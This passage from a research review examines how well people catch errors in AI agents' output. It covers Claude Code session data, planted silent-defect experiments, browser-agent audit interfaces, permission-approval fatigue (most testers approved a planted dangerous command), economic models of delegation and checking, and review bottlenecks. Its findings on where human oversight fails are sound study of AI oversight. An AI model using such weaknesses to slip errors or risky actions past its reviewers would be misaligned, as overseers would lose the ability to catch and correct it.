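A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applied to the task, not the person's job, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which reconciliation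 rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert.

The model also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A success counted as "verified" only if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code, or the user confirming that the result was right. Sessions "hit trouble" if they contained errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
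|---|---|---|
| **All sessions** | | |
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| **Sessions that hit trouble** | | |
| Verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Failed with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of task, subject, month and estimated value, and separate software workers from everyone else.

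Verified success rose by at least 13 points from novice to intermediate and by at most five from intermediate to expert. Even in sessions that hit trouble, intermediates were about as likely as experts to achieve at least partial success. This pattern suggests that the ability to direct and correct an agent is not limited to a few exceptional people. Working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. Coding experience mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

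The study could still have missed a small elite within the expert category. If one expert in 20 succeeded 90% of the time and the rest succeeded 30% of the time, the average for experts would be only 33%.

### Why success is a poor measure of error-catching

Success rates can also differ only slightly between groups whose catch rates differ a lot. The success rate is a + (1 − a)c, where a is the share of tasks Claude does correctly without help and c is the share of failures the user catches and fixes. If a is 80%, intermediates who catch 30% of failures succeed 86% of the time, and experts who catch 60% succeed 92% of the time. The experts catch twice as many failures, but their success rate is only six points higher. This is another example of the AI floor that Peh and colleagues describe.

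Looking only at sessions that hit trouble reduces this problem, because Claude has already failed at something in them. But the trouble was usually visible, as an error message or a failed test, so these sessions are mainly evidence of whether people can recover from a failure they know about, and weaker evidence of who notices a hidden one.

Errors that nobody notices can count as successes. If a script passes its tests but calculates refunds wrongly, and the user accepts it, the transcript looks like a verified success. If the user spots the mistake and complains, the transcript contains a sign of failure. A careful checker could therefore score worse than a careless one on the same faulty output.

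The expertise rating is also imperfect, because it comes from the same transcript as the success rating and depends partly on what users asked Claude to verify. Some of the link between expertise and success may therefore arise because people who check more do better, whatever they know about the subject. The rating model may also have mixed up intermediates and experts, which would make the gap between them look smaller than it is. Anthropic tested its ratings against automatic records and a stronger model, but considers the sessions too long and complex for human labels to establish which ratings are right.

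The comparison of troubled sessions may understate experts' advantage. Experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, the task's estimated value was about twice as high as for novices. Anthropic compared tasks of similar value, but value only roughly tracks difficulty, so experts may still have faced harder problems.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the finding that people can succeed without a coding background helps it sell Claude Code to more people. Anthropic did not know whether anyone later used the code. The study is good evidence that many competent people can get work done with an agent, but it is weak evidence of how many can catch the agent's mistakes.

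### Hidden defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues directly measured how often the 36 programmers in their experiment caught errors. Two of each person's six tasks contained a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Unlike in the Claude Code records, the benefit of skill did not clearly level off. However, participants rated their own skill, only six were beginners and seven were advanced, and the gap between intermediate and advanced programmers could easily be due to chance. Experience with AI agents was not detectably related to how many defects people fixed.

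The results also allow a rough test of whether a few people caught most of the defects. Of the 35 participants with results for both silent defects, six fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had the same 39% chance of fixing each defect, about five would have fixed both, 17 one and 13 neither. The close match is evidence against a sharp split between people who catch nearly everything and people who catch nearly nothing. But two defects per person are too few to rule out a small group who catch far more than the rest. If one person in ten caught 90% of defects and the others caught 34%, about six or seven would fix both, which is also close to the observed result.

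In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A reviewer could catch this error by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example. To choose that test, the reviewer must first realize that the code might mishandle refunds.

Most misses happened because people never ran a test that could reveal the defect. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these they only did something general, such as ask the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they obtained evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised it. Help with choosing tests might therefore improve oversight more than help with reading the results, at least for short programs like these.

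Participants' confidence was little help in identifying bad reviews. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

Learning about earlier mistakes may have made participants more careful. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One said that seeing the results made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, and people at work rarely get feedback this quickly.

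Any extra care after a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier findings on complacency.

### When an agent's steps look reasonable

Programmers can run tests, but someone who asks an agent to research a question online often has to judge the answer from a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

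In one task, participants used the agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Recognising these errors did not require specialist knowledge.

In the next study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the types of summary, so some of this gap may reflect difficulty. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and an agent can make mistakes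 in carrying out a sensible plan.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the list with a detailed record of the agent's actions and compared this interface with the existing one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small improvement came entirely from a drop in wrongly rejected correct answers, from two to none.

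The new interface did make correct rejections faster, at an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent recorded as met, and the agent was sometimes wrong. With so few participants, these differences are uncertain. The catch rate may also be higher than in everyday use, because many participants redid the task themselves in a browser.

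Passi and Singh found that specialists also have trouble checking an agent's process. They observed this during fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory where an agent used one fly to represent the whole group. In another task there, an agent had to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right legs, which should move alternately when a fly walks. If the graph didn't show them alternating, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

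This is an efficient check, but it can miss smaller errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. Someone who knows how flies walk but not how the two languages number their data could easily miss the error.

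The scientists in this laboratory were testing agents, so their job was to look for failures, and they had records to compare with a defined method. Most users have less time and less reason to look. The fieldwork shows that finding such errors can require time, records and a defined method, but it cannot show how often the errors occur.

The laboratory also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions prevent some mistakes, but the user has to work out the method and write it down. Short instructions save that effort but leave more of the agent's decisions to check. Passi and Singh therefore argue that organisations should give overseers dedicated time, the authority to stop or rerun an agent, and access to experts in the relevant field. The authority to stop an agent is of little use to overseers who can't tell when it should be stopped.

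### Polished output and routine approvals

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) examined whether people question work less when it looks finished. It looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, program or interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

| What the user did | Difference when there was an artifact |
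|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 14.7 points more often |
| Specified a format | 14.5 points more often |
| Identified missing context | 5.2 points less often |
| Checked facts | 3.7 points less often |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 3.1 points less often |

Low involvement does not explain the drop in checking, because people who made artifacts were also more likely to refine their work over several exchanges, which generally went along with more checking. They may have assumed that polished work was correct, or they may have checked it without telling Claude, for example by opening a web page to see whether it worked. Factual accuracy may also matter less for a page design than for a legal analysis. The index covers only checking within the conversation, so it cannot show whether people checked less overall. A better test would give people the same content in rough and polished form.

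Experience changes how people supervise agents. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a period of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

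Anthropic suggests that as users gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead watch for problems. This is plausible, but interrupting more often does not necessarily mean objecting more often, because a new user can object by refusing a permission request, while someone who has turned off the requests has to interrupt.

Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares also apply to experienced users, those users interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns, but how many turns needed such an interruption is unknown.

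Permission requests may get little attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. This could be sensible, since most of the commands were probably safe. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and put a clearly dangerous command in one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

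The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automatic system to replace most of these requests. Even so, more than 900 people approved a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. The decline over the session resembles the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, although people who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

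Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. They may often have rejected a plan because they had changed their minds or wanted something else, so this figure doesn't measure how often they caught mistakes. But it suggests that people think harder about a few important choices than about hundreds of small ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic system the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, so the approval figures partly describe a way of working that is now less common.

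### What people say about checking

Interviews can reveal checks that take place outside the AI tool. In a study published in September 2026, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask 129 people who had registered for its AI courses how they checked Claude's work. About half said they used something outside the conversation, such as source documents, test results, their own data, another person or a second AI. The AI Fluency Index would have missed many of these checks.

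Sixty-two participants named a barrier to checking. The most common was lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. Some people without technical backgrounds could not tell whether Claude's code or software design was good. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice.

This agrees with the Claude Code finding that novices do worst, but the interviews probably understate how much time matters. The participants had chosen to take a course and give an unpaid interview, so they may have been less busy and more interested in checking than most workers. Some workers in the survey by Lee and colleagues did mention time.

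Interviews may also reveal a lack of expertise more easily than complacency. Someone who cannot understand a piece of code usually realizes this, but someone who skims a document and misses a mistake may believe they checked it.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey of 1,503 American adults by Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit. The sample matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never.

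People who checked often said that they had seen AI make mistakes, that the topic was important, or that they would be embarrassed to pass on something wrong. People who didn't check said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking defeated the purpose of using it. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote.

A quarter of those who answered said they compared results with other sources. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this second approach may fail when the output contains only subtle errors. It is also less useful to people who know little about the subject, because fewer mistakes will look suspicious to them.

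The survey took place in May 2025, when fewer people used agents, and respondents may have exaggerated how much they checked. Even accurate answers would not show how well they checked. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded extra checks in 92% of cases with a silent defect, but participants fixed only 39% of the defects. If a survey had asked those programmers whether they had checked the code, their oversight would have looked much better than it was.

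### Errors nobody noticed

The course participants gave Anthropic 18 substantial accounts of mistakes by Claude that they had at first missed. Half of the people who gave one said they had changed how they worked, for instance by making Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation, or by approving each step of a long task instead of only the result. These interviews cover only errors that somebody eventually found. People who never learned of a mistake would have none to report and no reason to change how they worked.

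Poor checkers can overestimate a model's reliability. If 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors sees a mistake in 8% of outputs, while one who catches 20% sees a mistake in only 2%. The weaker reviewer has more reason to trust the model and may check even less. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed had stopped checking because the AI usually seemed accurate. They may have been right, but they could not know from their own experience how many errors they had missed.

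An organisation can estimate how many errors went unnoticed by having two people check the same work separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, there were about 30 in total. The two reviewers found 25 different errors, so there were about five that neither found.

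This estimate is probably too low. Both reviewers will tend to find the obvious mistakes and miss the subtle ones, so their lists will overlap more than they would by chance. Both might miss a defect like the one-frame shift. Planted errors can show how often reviewers miss that kind of mistake, but only if someone already knows to plant it.

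## Formal models of why checking ability may divide workers

A reviewer may miss an error because they cannot recognise it or because they decided that looking for it was not worth the effort. These two causes look the same in daily work, but economists and computer scientists have built models that separate them. Some of these models predict that AI will widen the differences between workers even if everyone makes sensible choices. The models describe the conditions under which this would happen, but they are not evidence that it is happening.

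### A choice between working, delegating and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models one worker doing one task. The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating the task to an AI, and s, the effort spent checking the AI's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worker finds an error, they discard the output and do the task by hand.

If there is an error, the worker finds it with probability φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's verification ability and s is effort. The probability is zero with no effort, and each additional unit of effort raises it by less than the one before.

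Let p_w be the worker's chance of success alone and p_a the AI's. The overall chance of success is then

p = (1 − d)·p_w + d·[p_a + (1 − p_a)·φ·p_w].

The last term covers the cases in which the AI fails, the worker notices, and the worker then gets it right. If C is the cost of doing the task by hand and checking costs s, the expected cost is

cost = (1 − d)·C + d·[s + (1 − p_a)·φ·C].

In the paper's default example, the worker makes the choice, gaining 8 from a success and losing 6 from a failure. The worker's utility is 8p − 6(1 − p) − cost, where p is the probability of success and cost measures the worker's effort. The institution has more at stake but bears only 30% of the effort cost, so its utility is 14p − 12(1 − p) − 0.3·cost.

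### A worked example

The defaults set the worker's chance of success at 0.75 and the AI's at 0.65. Suppose doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 2.5. Working alone then gives the worker 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5, or 2.0. Delegating without checking gives 14 × 0.65 − 6, or 3.1. The worker therefore delegates, despite knowing the AI is less accurate.

Finding an error is worth 8 to the worker, which is the expected 10.5 from redoing the task minus the 2.5 it takes to redo it. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so the expected value of checking is 2.8φ − s, where φ is the chance of catching an error that is present and s is the effort spent checking. The first bit of effort returns 5.6α per unit, where α is the worker's checking ability, so checking is worthwhile only if α is above about 0.18. A worker with α = 0.1 would get back only 0.56 per unit and doesn't check. For a worker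 with α = 1, the return starts at 5.6, and the worker keeps checking until it falls to 1. In general, workers above the threshold stop when (1 + 2αs)² = 5.6α, which makes the best effort s = (√(5.6α) − 1)/(2α).

| Worker | Checking effort | Errors caught | Chance of success | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, any α | none | none | 0.75 | 2.0 | 6.75 |
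| Delegates, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0.65 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, α = 0.2 | 0.15 | 6% | 0.66 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Delegates, α = 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 0.71 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Delegates, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 0.76 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Delegates, α = 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Before AI, all these workers succeeded 75% of the time, regardless of their verification ability. With AI, their success rate ranges from 65% to 80%. The break-even point is α ≈ 0.47. The institution breaks even at a slightly lower α, about 0.37, because it also benefits slightly from the effort saved.

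If α were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 18% of workers would check nothing, another 29% would check but still do worse than they did alone, and the other 53% would improve. The model produces a wide spread of results and a cluster of people at the bottom, but no small elite at the top. An elite would appear only if high values of α were already rare, and the model takes α as given. Increases in α also help less at higher levels. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 11 points of success, while going from 0.5 to 1 adds fewer than five.

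AI also changes which workers an employer would want to keep. Huang and colleagues set a pass mark of 6.4 for the institution's utility. The worker with α = 0.1 passes when working by hand but fails with AI. A very slow worker, whose cost of doing the task by hand is 5, fails without AI, with a utility of 6.0, but passes with AI if α = 1, with a utility of 7.8.

### Over-delegation without any bias

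When the worker with α = 0.1 delegates, they give up ten points of accuracy, which lowers their utility by 1.4, but save effort worth 2.5. For the institution, the same loss of accuracy lowers utility by 2.6, and the saved effort is worth only 0.75. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation because the choice benefits the worker but harms the institution. It occurs even though nobody in the model has automation bias or is complacent. If the worker and the institution had identical utilities, giving the worker access to AI could never leave the institution worse off.

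This suggests changing the worker's incentives. A worker with α = 0.1 who felt the institution's full gains and losses would go back to doing the task by hand, but only by a narrow margin. Another option in the paper is to pay workers for checking. With a payment of 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker with α = 0.3 would raise their effort from 0.49 to 0.75 and catch 31% of errors instead of 23%. The institution's utility would rise from 6.3 to 6.6, even after the payment. But the payment would not get the worker with α = 0.1 to check, because the effort would still outweigh the benefit to them. The employer would also need to observe how much effort workers put into checking, and a record that someone opened a document is not enough to show that.

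Workers can delegate harmfully even when their beliefs about the AI's accuracy are correct, but mistaken beliefs make the problem worse. If workers think the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, a wider range of workers delegate harmfully. A tight time limit has a similar effect, because workers who don't have time to do the task by hand have to delegate it, however well they can check the output.

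### Where behaviour jumps and where it doesn't

In the example above, every worker delegates, and checking effort rises fast but smoothly from zero once α passes 0.18. The example therefore doesn't illustrate the claim in the paper's abstract that arbitrarily small differences in verification ability can lead to sharply different behaviour.

The jumps happen when people choose between working by hand and delegating. Utility is linear in d, so the best choice is always 0 or 1. A worker with α = 0.1 switches to delegating when the cost of manual work passes 1.4. Raising that cost from 1.39 to 1.41 therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%, because the worker stops doing the task by hand and delegates it unchecked.

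Verification ability causes a jump only among workers who are quick enough at the task to be near this boundary. Suppose manual work costs 1.0. The worker does everything by hand until α reaches about 0.35, then delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.75. At that point, success falls from 75% to 74% and the institution's utility from 7.2 to 7.0. Training that made this worker a slightly better checker could therefore make the results slightly worse by making delegation worthwhile for the worker, though more training would reverse the loss.

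How sharp the jumps are depends on the assumed costs. When Huang and colleagues add a cost of 0.1d² to delegating, the worker with α = 0.1 moves gradually from no delegation to full delegation as the cost of manual work rises from 1.4 to 1.6. In another version, the first bit of checking has a disproportionately high cost, and checking effort itself jumps from zero to a substantial level. That version may be closer to office work, where a reviewer often has to find the sources or set up a test before learning anything.

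### Better AI and less checking

Checking is worth less when there are fewer errors to find. If the AI in the example were right 90% of the time, the worker with α = 1 would cut their effort from 0.68 to 0.13, and their catch rate would fall from 58% to 21%. Workers with α below about 0.63 would not check at all, and if the AI were right 95% of the time, nobody in the table would check.

Results still improve in this case, since the best checker now succeeds 92% of the time. But the worker in the model bases their effort on the average error, so the falling catch rate is dangerous if the few remaining errors are much worse than average.

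Better AI can also make results worse. Suppose a worker has α = 0.1 and manual work costs 1.0. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, manual work is worth 3.5 and delegation 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegation becomes worth 3.8, so the worker delegates without checking and succeeds 70% of the time. The loss disappears once the AI is as accurate as the worker, so the problem arises only while the AI is good enough that people delegate to it but still less accurate than they are.

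### Assumptions that flatter the good checkers

The model assumes that a worker who rejects an AI error then succeeds as often as usual. But in the experiment with tutors, people also did worse on the items that GPT-4 got wrong. If the worker in the example succeeds only half the time on tasks the AI fails, while still succeeding 75% of the time overall, checking is less rewarding. Even the worker with α = 1 then catches only 44% of errors and succeeds 73% of the time. This worker would do better working alone but still prefers to delegate, so the group that the model predicted would gain from AI no longer does.

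The model also leaves out false rejections. If the worker with α = 1 rejected 10% of the AI's correct outputs and redid them, the success rate would fall by about 1.6 percentage points, which is tolerable when the AI is wrong 35% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a worker who checked the same way would lose slightly more correct outputs by redoing them than they gained by fixing errors.

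There is little evidence for the model's numbers. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate them for one radiologist, using the chest X-ray experiment in which doctors gave AI predictions too little weight. Of 38 cases, the radiologist got 17 right alone and 15 right with AI, while the AI alone got 14 right. The estimate of the radiologist's verification ability therefore depends on the one additional case that the radiologist with AI got right compared with the AI alone. The calculation also excluded cases in which the radiologist overruled a correct AI, because the model doesn't account for them. Huang and colleagues fairly present the calculation as an illustration, not a test.

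### When effort builds skill

In that model, ability never changes. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) instead models ability as growing with effort and fading with time. The worker's ability and effort and the AI's help all contribute to output, with diminishing returns. Workers add effort only until the extra output is no longer worth it, so they put in less when the AI helps more. If ability were fixed and the AI completely reliable, better AI could therefore never reduce output.

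In an extended version of the model, people can move between skill levels. They move up more often when they make more effort, and they slip down at a constant rate. A better AI reduces effort, so over time more people end up at the lower levels. Average output can then fall even though nobody at any given level produces less.

For example, suppose that skilled workers produce 12, unskilled workers produce 8, and each group makes up half of the workforce, for an average of 10. A better AI raises skilled workers' output to 13. Unskilled workers use it to save effort, so they still produce 8, but they practise less and become skilled half as often as before. In the long run, only a third of the workforce is skilled, and the average falls to 9.7. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

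The loss requires that skill responds strongly to effort compared with the AI's direct benefit, and that skill fades quickly without practice. Basic skills that people rarely lose would be safe. With two skill levels and both conditions met, output rises as the AI improves, then falls, then rises again once the AI can make up for the missing skill. The prediction also depends on people not practicing elsewhere. The evidence that AI use erodes experienced workers' skill is so far mixed.

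### When the AI sometimes fails

Aouad and colleagues also allow the AI to fail. It helps with probability q and otherwise contributes nothing, and the worker must choose how much effort to make before finding out whether it helped.

Suppose a task needs one unit of input, from the worker or an AI, and the worker's utility is output minus 0.3 per unit of effort. Without AI, a worker with no skill does the whole job and produces 1. Now add an AI that can do the whole job but works only 60% of the time. Effort is useful only when the AI fails, so a unit of it adds 0.4 to output on average. This is more than 0.3, so the worker still does the whole job. If the AI's reliability rises to 80%, a unit of effort adds only 0.2 and the worker stops. Average output falls from 1 to 0.8, but the worker's utility rises from 0.7 to 0.8 because they no longer put in any effort.

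Like the jumps in the first model, this sudden stop comes from the simple linear example. With smoother assumptions, effort declines gradually. Improving what an unreliable AI can do then reduces output at first if the returns to extra input diminish at an increasing rate, but always raises output if they diminish at a decreasing rate.

The loss would disappear if workers could see whether the AI had failed before deciding how hard to work, and the ability to verify its output gives them that information.

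### How two peaks form

In the full version of the model, people see the AI's output and judge whether it is good. Unskilled people's judgments are no more accurate than chance, and accuracy rises with skill. The paper illustrates this with two types of worker, one who cannot judge the output at all and one who judges it perfectly.

In this example, the AI is still 80% reliable and the effort cost is still 0.3. Skill contributes 0.2 to the task for the first type and 0.6 for the second.

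| | Unskilled, cannot judge | Skilled, judges perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Effort without AI | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Effort with AI, on average | 0 | 0.08 |
| Output without AI | 1 | 1 |
| Output with AI, on average | 0.84 | 1 |

Without AI, the unskilled worker has to try harder to finish the job and so gets more practice, which helps them catch up. With AI, the unskilled worker makes no effort, because it would be wasted four times out of five and they can't tell when it is needed. The skilled worker recognises the AI's failures and steps in, and so gets more practice than the unskilled worker, though both practise less than they would without AI.

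Aouad and colleagues then add a worker in the middle, who also judges the output perfectly. Suppose that people who make some effort move up twice as often as they slip down, and people who make none move up half as often. (Any amount of effort in this example counts equally.) In the long run, the population would look like this:

| Skill level | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14% | 40% |
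| Middle | 29% | 20% |
| High | 57% | 40% |

The middle empties because people who reach it keep practising and tend to move on, while people who fall to the bottom tend to stay there. Aouad and colleagues call this skill polarisation, meaning a distribution with at least two separate peaks. In these figures, however, the upper peak shrank by 30%, as the middle did, though it still holds 40% of the population. Such a split would be a serious problem for training, but it would leave more than a handful of capable overseers.

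The paper proves that two peaks can occur for some rates of forgetting and some sets of skill levels, but not that they are likely. If people who made no effort moved up slightly more often than they slipped down, perhaps because their employer trained them, the example would have a single peak at the top. The split also requires judgement to improve with skill. If everyone judged the AI equally well, there would be one peak.

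Two simplifications matter for oversight. Workers get an impression of whether the AI has failed without any effort, whereas real checking takes time. A failed AI also contributes nothing, whereas a real one may produce a convincing mistake that leaves the work worse than if nobody had used it. The first model includes the effort of checking but keeps ability fixed, while the second lets ability change but treats checking as effortless. In a model where checking takes effort and ability can change, the least able workers might do even worse, since they would have little reason to check and little chance to learn how.

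### Gaps that narrow before they widen

Other models predict a different path. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish skill at carrying out a task from the judgement to spot possible improvements and know what to do with a result. In their main example, a worker's value is Γ·(K·s + θ/s). Here s is now skill at carrying out the task, θ is the AI tool's quality, K is a constant, and Γ grows with the number of opportunities for improvement the worker spots.

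The term θ/s, the tool's quality divided by the worker's skill, is largest for the least skilled workers. With K = 8 and Γ = 1, a tool of quality 1 raises a worker with skill 0.5 from 4 to 6 and a worker with skill 1 from 8 to 9, so the gap between them falls from 4 to 3. But Γ, which reflects how many opportunities a worker spots, multiplies everything, including the tool's benefit. The same tool raises a worker with skill 0.5 who spots 50% more opportunities (Γ = 1.5) from 6 to 9, so this worker's lead over an equally skilled worker with Γ = 1 grows from 2 to 3. If workers differ enough in skill relative to how much they differ in spotting opportunities, overall inequality falls when the tool is weak but eventually rises as the tool gets stronger.

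On this account, the levelling effect in the early trials of customer support and writing could be temporary. The account is less informative about catching errors, because the judgement that widens the gap is the ability to notice opportunities. The ability to tell whether a result is worth acting on is closer to oversight, but in this example it does not change how much a worker gains from the tool. Agrawal and colleagues note that it could under other assumptions. Skill is also fixed, so loss of skill does not explain the widening gap.

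Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, weigh immediate productivity gains against skill erosion, and distinguish a benefit of AI that is the same for everyone from one that grows with expertise. According to Aouad and colleagues, this model also predicts that workers' skills will diverge, but because of how expertise and AI combine rather than a choice about effort. The prediction is slightly more credible because different mechanisms lead to similar results. However, observing a split would not reveal which mechanism caused it, or whether people differed from the start in how well they chose advice, as may have happened among the Kenyan entrepreneurs.

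### Data that would test the models

Testing the first model requires measuring ability separately from effort, which is not possible with ordinary work records. In the worked example, workers with α = 0.2 and α = 1 catch 6% and 58% of errors when they choose their own effort, a tenfold difference. If both had to check with effort 0.68, they would catch 21% and 58%, less than a threefold difference. Catch rates from daily work can therefore make checking ability look far more concentrated than it is, because weaker checkers also have less reason to try.

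An employer could give all reviewers the same planted errors twice, once with a fixed time for checking and once letting them choose how long to check. If the weaker reviewers fell behind mainly when they could choose, better incentives or easier checks should help. If they fell equally far behind with a fixed time, they would need training or someone else to do the checking.

Existing experiments give the incentive explanation limited support. The accuracy bonuses for greenhouse-gas checkers and radiologists made no clear difference, although larger ones might. The model also doesn't easily explain why students in the flight simulator missed events they could have seen by glancing at a gauge. Checking that takes so little effort should be worthwhile for nearly everyone, so some lapses probably come from inattention rather than a decision not to check.

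To test the second model, researchers would have to follow the same people for years. They would test them regularly without AI, record how much of their work they still did themselves, and check whether the middle of the distribution of test scores emptied. They could also train a random half of the participants to judge AI output. If the model is right, the trained half should step in more often when the AI fails, and their own skill should then improve. If training made people better judges without changing how much they practised, that would be evidence against the model.

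These tests would have to be long as well as frequent. Suppose half of a workforce catches 40% of errors and the other half 60%. On a test with 20 planted errors, luck alone would spread each group's scores so widely that the combined scores would form a single peak around 50%. With 100 planted errors, they would form two peaks.

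## More output than skilled reviewers can read

If only some people can reliably catch a model's errors, an institution that delegates more work to models has to choose which outputs those people will read. New experts take years to train, so the experts' total reading time stays roughly fixed while AI output grows.

Software development at Anthropic is an extreme case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude was writing over 90% of code contributions by September, and that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

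The jump from eight to 45 may partly reflect a change of measure, because a few people running many agents can raise an average without affecting the typical engineer. Code volume is also a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an independent analysis that put the company's AI development at about twice the speed of a year earlier. But volume still matters for oversight, because someone has to review unnecessary code as well as useful code.

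Anthropic warned that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and said this had already begun to happen. The warning follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing and 20 of review. If writing becomes eight times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 30. Even if writing took no time, the project would take 20 hours. To go faster than that, a company would have to speed up review or review less carefully.

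Anthropic also has a Claude model review every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's website. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the model review helps, but about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got past both.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined how human review changed as code output grew in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Excluding accounts that submit code in bulk, people still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36%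 on changes with signs of AI use.

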